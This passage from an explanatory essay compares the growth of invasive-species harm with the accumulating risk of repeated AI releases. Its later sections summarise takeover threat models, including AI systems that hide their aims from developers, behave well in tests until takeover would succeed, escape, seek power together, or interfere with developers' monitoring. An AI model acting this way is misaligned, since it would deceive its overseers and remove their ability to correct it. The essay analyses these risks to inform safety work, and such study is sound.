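where *A* is the number of species that establish each year, *s* is the share that become harmful, and *c* is the yearly cost of each harmful species. After 50 years there are 1,000 harmful species, so yearly harm is 1,000 units. The accumulated total is 20 + 40 + … + 1,000, or 25,500 units. Harm has risen every year although arrivals never increased.

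Now suppose that people remove a share *r* of the harmful species each year. The formula becomes

*H*(*t*) = (*A* × *s* × *c* / *r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*)

If *r* is 2%, yearly harm approaches a ceiling of 1,000 units. At that level, people would remove 20 harmful species a year, the same number that arrive.

| Year | Yearly harm, no removal | Total so far, no removal | Yearly harm, 2% removed | Total so far, 2% removed |
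|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 183 | 1,037 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 25,500 | 636 | 18,844 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 101,000 | 867 | 57,498 |

Doubling the removal rate lowers the ceiling as much as halving the number of arrivals, so in the long run persistence matters as much as the arrival rate. Persistence also determines how long the harm lasts if arrivals stop. If no new species came after year 50, yearly harm would stay at 1,000 units forever without removal, but with 2% removal it would halve in about 34 years.

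First records count species that have already established, so the model must not discount them again for failed introductions. Under the "tens rule", a hypothesis about invasions listed in *Mechanistic reconciliation of community and invasion ecology*, about 10% of introduced species establish and about 10% of those become invasive. Only the second step applies to the 200 species in the example, but it is easy to apply both by mistake and predict two harmful species a year instead of 20.

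The 10% in the example is close to the share of established species that IPBES lists as invasive. That share is only a rough guide to how many new arrivals will become invasive, because many of the listed species have had a century or more to spread.

Harmful species can also decline on their own. The same list includes the "reckless invader", a species whose population grows rapidly soon after introduction and then shrinks or dies out. The budgerigar in Florida may be an example. In the model, such declines would have the same effect as a higher removal rate.

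### More species or more individuals

The model treats harm as proportional to the number of species, but growing trade can also bring more individuals of the same species. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2009) called the number of species introduced to a place its colonization pressure. Propagule pressure combines how many individuals of one species people introduce and how often they introduce them.

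Suppose 500 crates each carry a few insects of a single species, and each group has a 1% chance of establishing. If every crate contains a different species, five species should establish on average. If all the crates contain the same species, it has a 99% chance of establishing but can add only one species to the country's list.

The link between propagule pressure and establishment is so consistent that some ecologists treat it as a null model, the default explanation to rule out before proposing others (*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*). The effect eventually levels off, as in the example. In the simulated plant communities of *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, raising the number of introduced individuals to 100 a year did not increase the number of successful invasions. How the individuals arrive may matter too. *Parsing propagule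 pressure* found that the number of introductions affected success, but the size of each introduction did not.

Once a species is established in a country, later introductions add no new first records, but they can still add to the harm. *Invasion debt* (Rouget, Robertson and colleagues, 2016) includes propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals are introduced and how often, among the factors that determine how much further a species will spread. A country that imports more from its old trading partners could therefore gain few new species and still suffer growing damage from the ones it has.

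### A few species do most of the damage

Harm differs enormously between species. *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* describes a database of published cost estimates that began with 2,419 entries. In *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021) analysed the 1,319 entries they considered most robust. They could assign $591 billion of costs to a single group (plants, invertebrates or vertebrates). Mammals accounted for about $146 billion of this and plants for $8.9 billion, although plants make up at least a third of established alien species and mammals about 1%.

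Missing data explain part of this contrast, since Diagne and colleagues had 221 estimates for plants and 526 for vertebrates. Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs*, estimated the costs of 162 invasive species in countries where they live but have no reported costs. In the corrected version of the paper, the estimated costs of plants and mammals are almost equal, at about $254 billion each for 1960–2022.

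Because so few mammal species have established, the average alien mammal still appears far more costly than the average alien plant. The comparison is rough because the 162 species are those that already had reliable cost estimates, not a random sample. But it suggests that the twentieth-century fall in mammal introductions may have prevented a good deal of harm, even though it barely affected the global count of alien species.

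This inequality also affects how much harm removing a species prevents. Suppose that 19 of the 20 harmful species that arrive each year cause 0.1 units of harm each and the other causes 18.1. The yearly total is still 20 units, but removing the most harmful species would prevent about 90% of it. If such species were rarer still, a decade without serious damage might only mean that none had happened to arrive.

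Harm also differs between places. *Invasive species hit the Global South significantly harder than previously assumed* (2026), a release on the German science news service idw, describes a study by Bacher, Pyšek, Seebens and others in *Science*. Earlier assessments had found the most damage in North America and Europe, where ecologists do the most research and report the most invasive species. To correct for this uneven reporting, Bacher's team used a database of over 22,000 documented impacts in 172 countries. They divided the number of severe impacts, such as the local extinction of a native population, by the total number of reported local ecological impacts.

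By this measure, harm was more severe in the Global South. Species that caused damage in both the North and the South did 50% more harm in the South. The researchers attribute the difference to growing trade combined with weaker government and less management of invasions. In their statistical models, good governance and active management reduce severity. So the number of alien species in a country doesn't reliably show how much harm they do there.

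The measure does not depend on how many impacts researchers report, but it could still depend on which ones they report. If ecologists with small budgets study only the most dramatic invasions, a larger share of their reports will describe severe harm. Comparing the same species in both regions rules out the explanation that the South has more harmful species, but it does not remove this problem.

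### When invaders affect each other

The model adds up the harm each species would do alone. In an invasional meltdown, alien species help one another and together do more harm than that sum. For example, an alien bird might spread the seeds of an alien shrub that then crowds out native plants.

Such interactions could make harm grow faster than the number of species, because doubling the number of species roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Twenty species form 190 pairs, while 40 form 780. If each species did one unit of harm by itself and each pair added 0.01 units, the harm from interactions would be about 10% of the direct harm with 20 species and about five times the direct harm with 1,000. This example exaggerates the danger because most of the world's invaders never meet, but meltdown could still matter more as species accumulate in one place.

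Alien species can also offset each other's harm, a possibility associated with Jackson's 2015 work on interactions among invasive animals. Two insects that would each destroy 30% of a crop might together destroy 51% rather than 60%, because the second can eat only what the first has left. One invader may also eat another. Whether species mainly offset or amplify each other's harm probably varies from place to place, so adding up their separate harms is a reasonable starting point, but the total could be much too high or much too low.

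### Harm already on its way

In the example, harmful species also began doing harm immediately. Suppose each of these species does no harm for its first 20 years. If nobody removes any, yearly harm after 50 years is 600 units, because only the species from the first 30 years have become harmful. If arrivals then stopped, yearly harm would still rise to 1,000 units over the next 20 years. Ecologists use the term invasion debt for the establishment, spread and harm still to come from past introductions.

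Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011), in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, compared the number of established alien species in 28 European countries with indicators of each country's social and economic activity in 1900 and in 2000. Across groups ranging from mosses to mammals, the numbers matched the 1900 indicators more closely. Recent activity mattered more for birds and insects, which disperse well. The researchers conclude that the full consequences of today's activity will probably not appear for several decades.

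The correlation across 28 countries could have other explanations. Countries that were rich in 1900 may also have had more naturalists, and therefore more complete species lists. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* provides some further support for a lag, since past levels of trade and governance generally explained recent numbers of established species better than recent levels did. But its historical data went back only to 1996, so it cannot confirm a lag of a century. Both studies counted species and did not measure harm.

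Rouget and colleagues divide the debt into four parts:

- introduction debt, the number of further species that people will introduce;
- establishment debt, the number of species already introduced that will go on to become invasive;
- spread debt, the additional area that invasive species will occupy;
- impact debt, the additional harm that they will do.

Rouget and colleagues calculate introduction debt by adding up each absent species' chance of arriving within *T* years, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T* if its yearly chance is *p*. With 1,000 candidate species and a yearly chance of 1% for each, about 182 would arrive in 20 years. They calculate this number separately from the rest of invasion debt because it is a forecast of future arrivals, not a consequence of past introductions.

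The study tested this approach by estimating how far Australian acacias, which are trees and shrubs that people have planted in South Africa, would spread there over 20 years. Fourteen acacia species were already invasive, and four more were expected to become invasive. The invaded area would grow by 62,260 square kilometres, or about 25%, and clearing the new growth would cost $594 million. South Africa's Working for Water programme had spent $83 million on clearing acacias between 1998 and 2008.

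The forecast assumes that the causes of invasion will not change. It measures harm by the cost of clearing, which is easier to estimate than damage, but Rouget and colleagues acknowledge that the two often do not correspond. They also found that most of the acacias likely to become invasive in southern Africa had already done so, whereas North and South America had a substantial establishment debt. A ban on importing new acacias would do little for South Africa over those 20 years, because most of the expected harm would come from plants already in the country.

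Soto and colleagues estimate that damage costs peak about 46 years after a species is introduced. Spending on management showed no such delay. If 46 years is typical, damage from species first recorded in 1996, when the global rate of first records peaked, may not peak until about 2042. The estimate is uncertain because the model that included this lag explained only about a third of the variation in damage costs.

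### Rising costs and rising reports

The main global data series on harm over time measures economic costs. Diagne and colleagues found $1.288 trillion in reported costs from alien species between 1970 and 2017, in 2017 dollars, or an average of $26.8 billion a year. Damage accounted for $892 billion and management for $66 billion, and the rest was mixed or unspecified. The yearly average rose to $83.3 billion in 2000–2009, then fell to $29.2 billion in 2010–2017, but the researchers think the fall mostly reflects the years it takes to publish an estimate.

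They therefore fitted statistical trends to the data, which suggested that costs had more than tripled every decade and had reached between $47 billion and $163 billion a year by 2017. Damage grew about sixfold per decade, while management spending grew less than twofold. They fitted these trends separately, so the damage and management rates do not combine exactly into the overall rate.

The IPBES assessment of 2023 gives a higher cost, over $423 billion in 2019, and a faster rise, at least fourfold every decade since 1970. Tripling in a decade means growth of 11.6% a year, and quadrupling means 14.9%. Between 1970 and 2017, the slower rate would multiply costs by about 175 and the faster one by about 675.

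Two more years of growth cannot explain why the IPBES figure is so much higher. Even at the faster rate, $163 billion in 2017 would become only about $215 billion in 2019. The rest of the gap probably comes from a larger set of estimates and different rules for including them. Both sources show that reported costs have risen very fast, but both rely on published estimates and share their biases.

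Costs have grown far faster than the number of alien species, although Diagne and colleagues write that the rise in costs mimics the rise in species. Since 37% of first records date from 1970 to 2014, the cumulative number grew by about 59% over that period. Costs that tripled every decade would have grown about 126-fold over the same period, so the average cost per recorded establishment would be about 80 times what it was in 1970.

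Some increase in damage per species is plausible because older invaders have spread, delayed damage has appeared, and a larger economy has more that can be damaged. In Soto's models, damage was higher in countries with larger economies and more farmland. But researchers have also reported costs more often, and Diagne and colleagues say they cannot yet separate the effect of this reporting from a real rise in costs.

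If the true cost doubled every decade and the share of it that researchers report grew by half, reported costs would triple every decade. If researchers had reported 10% of the true cost in 1970, they would be reporting about 67% by 2017. This pattern could therefore have lasted the whole period, but it could not continue for much longer because the share cannot exceed 100%. A better test of whether damage is rising would follow the same species in the same countries and estimate their costs by the same method each time.

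The totals also depend on how long each cost lasts. When a source gave no end date, Diagne and colleagues made conservative assumptions about duration. If they had assumed that every potentially recurring cost continued until 2017, their estimate for that year would have been 33 times higher, at $5.4 trillion. As in the invented example, assumptions about persistence can affect the result more than the number of species does.

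### Corrections and missing costs

Attempts to fill the gaps have produced very different totals, and some contained serious errors. Soto and colleagues first reported that the costs of their 162 species were more than 1,600% higher than the recorded amount. After the journal issued an *Author Correction* in October 2025, the paper's estimate is $784 billion, 518% more than the recorded $127 billion. The corrected yearly average is $12.45 billion, about a third of the $35 billion in Scimex's news item *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher*, which predates the correction. Science Media Centre Spain's *The economic cost of some invasive species may be 1600% higher* (2025) also gives the old percentage.

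Even the corrected paper is inconsistent. It still mentions a 17-fold discrepancy, which fits the old result, but the new total is about six times the recorded one. It also gives Asia's total as $20 billion but puts damage in Asia alone at $151 billion. Subtracting the other continents from the global total leaves about $157 billion for Asia. The paper's range for the global total, $228 billion to $5,025 billion, is wider than any of these discrepancies.

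*Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions* covers many more species, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate costs for 1,419 species in 184 countries. The estimated total for 1970–2020 was $10.3 trillion. Extrapolation is a sensible response to missing data, since a species can cause harm in countries that have not studied it. But it also carries any errors in the original estimates into new countries.

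Those errors can be large. Retraction Watch's *Authors crop estimate that was off by a factor of 60* (2021) describes how a paper overstated the cost of invasive species to African farming by about $3 trillion, more than the continent's yearly economic output. One of the paper's two errors was applying the wage cost of weeding a square kilometre to each hectare, a hundredth of that area.

*Widespread imprecision in estimates of the economic costs of invasive alien species* (2024) looked for less obvious problems using Benford's Law. In many collections of financial figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, so auditors treat large departures from this pattern as a warning sign. A departure can reveal rounding or guesswork but does not show whether the true costs are higher or lower than estimated.

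These totals also omit benefits. Diagne and colleagues note that some invaders have neutral or positive effects on local ecosystems and economies. The harlequin ladybird, for instance, threatens other ladybirds but also eats aphids. A full account would subtract such benefits, so rising costs do not by themselves prove that the net effect is getting worse.

But money is a poor measure of much of the harm to nature. Soto and colleagues cite research finding that invasions have contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions. If an alien predator wipes out a bird that lives on only one island, eradicating the predator will not bring the bird back. Such losses accumulate even if people quickly remove the species that caused them.

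## Repeated releases compared with a single trial

Harms that people can repair add up over a series of AI releases, so ten similar accidents do roughly ten times as much damage as one. An irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so the relevant estimate is the chance that it happens at any point in the series.

### A small risk taken many times

Suppose that every release has the same small chance, *p*, of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and that the releases are independent. One release is safe with probability 1 − *p*, two are both safe with probability (1 − *p*)^2, and *n* are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

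1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses an invented value of 0.1% for *p*. For comparison, the middle column gives the average number of recoverable accidents if each release had a 0.1% chance of causing one.

| Releases | Recoverable accidents, on average | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86% |

The two columns rise together at first. Later, doubling the releases still doubles the accidents, but the chance of a catastrophe flattens out because it cannot exceed 100%.

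Growth in the number of releases can matter more than the starting risk. At a steady 10 releases a year, developers make 200 releases in 20 years, and the chance of catastrophe is 18%. If the annual number starts at 10 and grows by 25% a year, they make about 3,430 releases, and the chance is 97%. That chance passes 50% only around the end of year 13, and almost half the releases come in the last three years. To bring the 20-year risk back to 18%, developers would have to make each release about 17 times safer.

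In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applies the same formula to real companies. Of the AI companies founded since 1982, 0.034% had a reported "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people, or seriously disrupted national or global interests. If every company's history were rerun independently with that same chance of a critical incident, at least one would occur 99.3% of the time. For major AI companies alone, the chance per company rises to 11%, but the chance of at least one incident falls to 65%. The percentages imply about nine major companies and more than 14,000 companies in all.

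The calculation gives near-certainty partly because Freitas-Groff estimated the chance per company from incidents that had already happened. A critical incident is also far less severe than extinction. But the calculation illustrates how a risk can be negligible for almost every company and still close to certain for the industry.

### Risk per event and risk per decade

Freitas-Groff mainly aims to estimate the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. He gathers reference classes and estimates the chance of extinction per event, within ten years and within fifty years. The same dangers can rank differently depending on the unit. Using work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he puts the chance that a biological attack kills everyone at about 1 in 11,000 for a wartime attack and 1 in 89,000 for a terrorist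 one. But he counts only six wartime attacks in 200 years, compared with about one terrorist attack a year, so terrorist attacks are about four times as dangerous per year.

His weighted averages for three reference classes also differ greatly by unit:

| Reference class | Extinction within 10 years | Extinction within 50 years | Extinction per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |
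| Arrival of a more capable species | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| AI incidents to date, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.014% | 0.072% | 0.0001% |

An asteroid impact is rare, so the risk per event is much higher than the risk per decade. In the last row the risk per decade is higher, but Freitas-Groff calls this a fluke of the statistical distributions he used. He has little faith in the row as a whole, because it extrapolates from a handful of deaths and none of those distributions fitted the data.

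The second row includes invasive mammals, which he regards as similar to AGI because they bring new abilities into an ecosystem. He estimates from a 2004 study of island birds that each introduced mammal predator adds about 0.6 percentage points to a bird species' chance of extinction, while each introduced herbivore adds nothing. If the predators acted independently, ten of them would add up to a risk of nearly 6%.

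Such a calculation makes sense for predators because each introduction is a separate event. Freitas-Groff's 8.9% estimate is for the invention of superhuman AGI, not the release of one more system. Applying it to ten successive releases would give a 61% chance of extinction, but it would count much the same danger ten times. An estimate of the risk from AGI as a whole already includes every system that developers go on to release.

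### When releases share a flaw

The formula also assumes that releases fail independently. In practice, systems built by similar methods may all be safe or all be dangerous, and nobody may know which. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that *p* is 1% for every release, and otherwise *p* is zero. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe in 1,000 releases is 10%, compared with 63% before, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the methods are dangerous and impossible if they are safe.

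Whenever people are unsure about a risk that all releases share, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than if each release carried the average risk independently. The average number of recoverable accidents would still be one per 1,000 releases, but 1,000 releases would produce no accidents nine times out of ten and about ten accidents the rest of the time.

Clustered failures are especially dangerous if the systems are in use at the same time. Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, describes how AI systems might disempower humanity without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a short period. A war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once, or one system's attempt could prompt others to join in. People might contain one escaped system before a second escaped six months later, but they would have much less chance to do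 so if the second escaped only a few days later. A shared flaw can therefore make a catastrophe less likely over a long series of releases, but several simultaneous failures more likely.

Safeguards can share flaws too. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails 18% of the time. The risk is about 0.1% if they fail independently, but 18% if a single flaw disables all four. Grossi (2025) examines a model of this kind in *What are the odds?*. It is often called a Swiss cheese model because each layer of protection has holes. Grossi argues that if we have no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it might first appear. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel, but nobody knows *p* for an AI release, and the one in ten used above only expresses that ignorance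 as a number.

### Learning and rising capability

The risk per release, *p*, also does not have to stay the same. If developers learn from each release, later ones may be safer. Suppose the first release has a 1% risk and release number *k* has a risk of 1%/*k*², so that the second has 0.25% and the tenth 0.01%. Even an endless series then has a total risk of only about 1.6%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.645. The first release accounts for more than half of the total, so this series is not very different from a single trial.

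Slower learning would not limit the risk in this way. In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a reader points out that if the attempts never stop, the risk per attempt has to shrink faster than 1/*n* to limit the total risk. That is correct because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but it grows extremely slowly. If release *k* carried a risk of 1%/*k*, the total risk would be 7% after 1,000 releases and 13% after a million, and it would take around 10^30 releases to reach 50%. Learning at this rate would therefore help a great deal over any realistic number of releases.

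In these examples, learning depends on the number of releases, but it might depend on time instead. Safety researchers may need a year to understand a failure, however many systems appear in the meantime. With 10 releases in the first year and a 0.1% risk from each, the yearly risk starts at about 1%. If the number of releases then grows by 25% a year while the risk of each falls by 20% a year, the two changes cancel out. The yearly risk stays at about 1%, and the total over 20 years is again 18%.

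More capable systems may also be more dangerous. Suppose there are 10 releases a year, and each release's risk of causing a catastrophe starts at 0.01% and doubles every year. The chance of a catastrophe is about 3% over the first five years and about 65% over ten. In the tenth year alone it is 41%, if there has been no catastrophe before then. Five years without a catastrophe would be likely, but would be little evidence about the safety of the next five.

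### What a clean record proves

If *p* is unknown but constant, safe releases are evidence that it is low. How strong this evidence is depends partly on what we believed beforehand. A common choice for someone who knows nothing is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under this prior, the chance that the first *n* releases are all safe is 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* safe releases, the chance that the next *m* are also safe is therefore

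(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* safe releases, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1% when *n* is 100. But the chance of at least one failure in another *n* releases is close to 50%, however large *n* is.

| Safe releases so far | Chance of a failure in the next 100 | Chance of a failure if the total doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 33% | 50% |
| 400 | 20% | 50% |
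| 800 | 11% | 50% |

Judging by the record, a developer who keeps releasing 100 systems per period becomes steadily safer. If the number of releases doubles each period, the additional releases offset the reassurance from past ones, and the risk per period never falls below about 50%. With growth of 25% a year, the yearly risk levels off at about 20%.

These percentages are high because the uniform prior is very pessimistic, giving the first release a 50% chance of disaster. Someone who started with the earlier belief, a 10% chance that *p* is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero, would be reassured much faster. After 100 safe releases, the chance that the methods are dangerous would fall from 10% to about 4%, and after 1,000 to about 1 in 200,000. The results differ because the uniform prior allows for every value between 0 and 1%, and a clean record cannot rule out the smallest of these.

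We can see this limit without choosing a prior. If *p* were 0.1%, there would be a 37% chance that 1,000 releases would all be safe, so a record that long would be unremarkable. The chance of an entirely safe record would fall to 1% only after about 4,600 releases, and at that risk a catastrophe would almost certainly happen before then.

Freitas-Groff uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the risk from AGI. He lists past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause human extinction, none of which did. His prior, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), also has an average of 50% but gives more weight than the uniform prior to values near zero and near 100%. After *n* safe inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

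1 / (2 + 2*n*)

The result depends on what counts as one invention. Freitas-Groff first groups inventions into distinct categories and gets a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a threatening invention. This estimate implies about ten categories. Counting the roughly 90 inventions individually lowers the chance to 0.5%. His third method uses the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed equally threatening, and gives 5.9%.

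Whether to count categories or individual inventions depends on how likely the inventions are to share flaws. If different types of bomb would be dangerous for the same reason, a tenth safe type adds less evidence than the first safe type of a very different invention. Likewise, a developer that split one AI release into ten minor updates would not make its safety record ten times as convincing.

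He also calculates an upper bound on the risk, set at the level where *n* safe inventions in a row would have only a 1% chance. This bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), which gives 37% if we count categories, 5% if we count inventions and 46% by the third method. The history of technology is therefore weak evidence against even quite large risks. Extending the period from ten years to fifty barely changes his main estimates, which become 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%. There are no past extinctions in either case, and the estimates probably rise slightly because fewer inventions are old enough to have a fifty-year record.

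Freitas-Groff considers the inventions estimate too high for a forecast because it starts from even odds and ignores other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. His estimates of the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines all his reference classes. He presents these estimates as a rough starting point for further argument.

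AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also rejects the starting point, arguing that existential risk from AI has no suitable reference class, unlike a driver's risk of an accident. Freitas-Groff replies to this type of objection that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which assumptions lead to high or low estimates. That is a good reason to compare them, but the estimates vary more than a thousandfold, which supports the critics' view that they are a poor basis for policy.

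Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so anyone who looks back will find no extinction on record, even if the risk was high. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural dangers such as asteroids. Records of recoverable accidents do not have this problem, because people survive to report them.

### The first critical try

A clean record is useful only if the next release resembles the earlier ones. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the most important release will not resemble them. According to the essay, developers must align an AI system, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend, on the "first critical try". This is the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they could not learn from this failure because nobody would survive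 it.

The essay gives reasons to expect trouble at that point. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems. A system cannot hide its aims from its developers until it is capable enough to deceive them, and it cannot face a real choice about whether to take over until a takeover would succeed. Developers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to anticipate all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked in a much more capable system.

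Yudkowsky compares this with the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions. He argues that the gap between today's AI systems and a superintelligent one is much larger than the gap between a test chamber and space, and that engineers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probe. A superintelligent system might also behave well in tests because it could tell that it was not yet powerful enough to win, just as someone who repays a ten-dollar loan might not repay a billion.

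He also rejects the reply that developers get many tries because they release many systems. Someone who starts a shoe company can redesign the shoe repeatedly, but if the company runs out of money, that attempt at a business is over. Similarly, a project can include many recoverable failures and still have only one chance as a whole.

The argument shows that an unrecoverable failure would allow no second attempt, but not that the failure is likely. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the bottle might contain a deadly poison, but we don't worry because this is extremely unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, including the moon landing, by practising under conditions that were similar enough but less dangerous. He thinks the worry about AI depends largely on the separate claim that developers cannot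 learn enough from such practice.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, readers quote earlier replies that make a similar point. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied developers could learn something, and that the dispute is about whether they can learn enough.

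We can put this disagreement into the formula for a clean record. Suppose there have been 1,000 safe releases. If all of them are fully relevant to the first superintelligent system, a uniform prior implies a 0.1% chance that it fails. If each is only a hundredth as relevant, the record counts as ten releases and the chance is 8%. If none is relevant, the chance stays at the prior of 50%. More safe releases of ordinary systems cannot show which weighting is right. Experiments on whether safety methods keep working as systems become more capable would be better evidence, although the final step would remain untested. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also calls the book's main thesis unproven, partly because the danger depends on what happens before the first superhuman system.

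The first critical try may not be the last. Carlsmith notes that developers could pass it and then build a more powerful system that could also take over. *AGI Ruin* claims that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If each of those five independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 41%. *AGI Ruin* concludes that whoever succeeds first must use that success to stop anyone else from building a misaligned system. So even the strongest case for treating AI as a single trial has to account for later trials, unless someone prevents them.

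Carlsmith would rather avoid the critical try by ensuring that no single system ever has the power to take over. He considers this possible if power remains widely spread and defences keep improving. But people might then depend on some AI systems to restrain others, and these systems could overpower humanity if they cooperated. He thinks this would be harder to prevent.

### Gradual erosion

A catastrophe might also have no single decisive moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions society relies on. Eventually, under the accumulative hypothesis, an event that society could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions include AI-generated propaganda, cyberattacks,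 mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. Researchers usually treat these as social or ethical problems, separate from existential risk, but Kasirzadeh argues that doing so overlooks how they might interact.

On this view, recoverable harms can contribute to irreversible ones, because the chance of catastrophe rises with the amount of unrepaired damage. Persistence therefore matters as much here as it does for invasive species. Suppose AI releases cause 20 lasting disruptions a year and society becomes liable to collapse once 600 have built up. If people repair 2% of them each year, the number reaches 600 after about 45 years. If they repair 4%, it levels off at about 500. No single release in this example is especially dangerous, so testing each one for its own catastrophic potential would miss the danger from accumulated damage.

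The hypothesis is plausible, but hard to test or to use in a forecast. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much damage society could withstand, and leaves setting critical thresholds to other work. Without a threshold, the same run of incidents could be a sign of approaching collapse or of a society that copes well. How quickly institutions recover would be easier to study. Slower recovery from each successive disruption would support Kasirzadeh's view, while stable or faster recovery would count against it.

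### Iterative deployment

Supporters of iterative deployment think developers should release systems in stages and correct problems as they appear. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a related strategy, in which developers of early AGI make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that catch and fix misaligned models. It compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer may not know how to align a model perfectly, but can still keep most mistakes from ending in failure.

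Bumpers reduce *p* by turning some catastrophes into recoverable accidents. If 5% of releases are seriously misaligned and developers catch 98% of those in time, the risk of an uncorrected failure is 0.1% per release. Developers would also learn from the failures they caught, so both percentages might improve. But the bumpers would have to keep working as systems became better at avoiding them. If the share caught fell from 98% to 90%, the risk would be five times as high, even if misalignment were no more common.

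A fault can also disable the means of correcting it. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to receive software updates on Mars. In 1982, engineers sent an update to improve how it managed its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact. An AI system that interfered with its developers' monitoring could create the same problem deliberately.

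Iterative deployment also needs time between releases. Suppose developers take six months to discover and fix a flaw that all their systems share. At 10 releases a year, about five more flawed systems would come out before the fix was ready. If releases grew by 25% a year, there would be nearly 700 in the twentieth year, and about 350 flawed systems would come out during a six-month delay.

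## How fast AI releases and recorded incidents are growing

Those examples used invented growth rates. The real number of AI releases depends on which systems people count, and some of the available counts show growth speeding up while others do not.

The number of new notable machine-learning models rose from 50 in 2020 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. The report used a February 2026 copy of data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI calls a model notable if the model advanced the state of the art, collected over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to develop, or was historically important.

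Late recording may explain the most recent fall. Epoch's staff generally add major models within two weeks of release but add others later, and few papers collect 1,000 citations in their first months. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's notable models doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. But Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, so its updated figure for China in 2024 must be above 30. The 15 probably came from an earlier edition, in which case later additions more than doubled it. Four more models would bring the worldwide total for 2025 above the current total for 2024.

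Broader counts kept rising while the number of notable models fell. *70 Years of AI*, a personal analysis of models published since 1950, reports 521 models for 2023 and 944 for 2024. An informal list of leading models in Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) shows a release every 17.4 days in 2023 (about 21 a year), every 6.6 days in 2024 (about 55) and every 4.3 days in 2025 (about 85). It includes another 55 releases in 2026 up to 31 July, a pace of about 94 a year. The yearly number of releases on this list is still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

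The largest count covers models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. According to AI World (2025), the first million took over 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second million took 335 days, or about 3,000 models a day. Contrary Research puts the total at over 2.4 million in January 2026, and baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) reports 2.96 million in an analysis that runs to August, which implies about 2,500 new models a day between the two totals. The totals are rounded and come from different compilers, so the drop in the daily rate may not be real, but additions no longer seem to be accelerating.

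Many of these entries are modified copies of other models, most often Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Copies can inherit a flaw from their base model, so their risks are not independent.

Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The number of firms is a poor measure of the number of agents, because one model can run as thousands of agents at once.

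### The forecast to 2028

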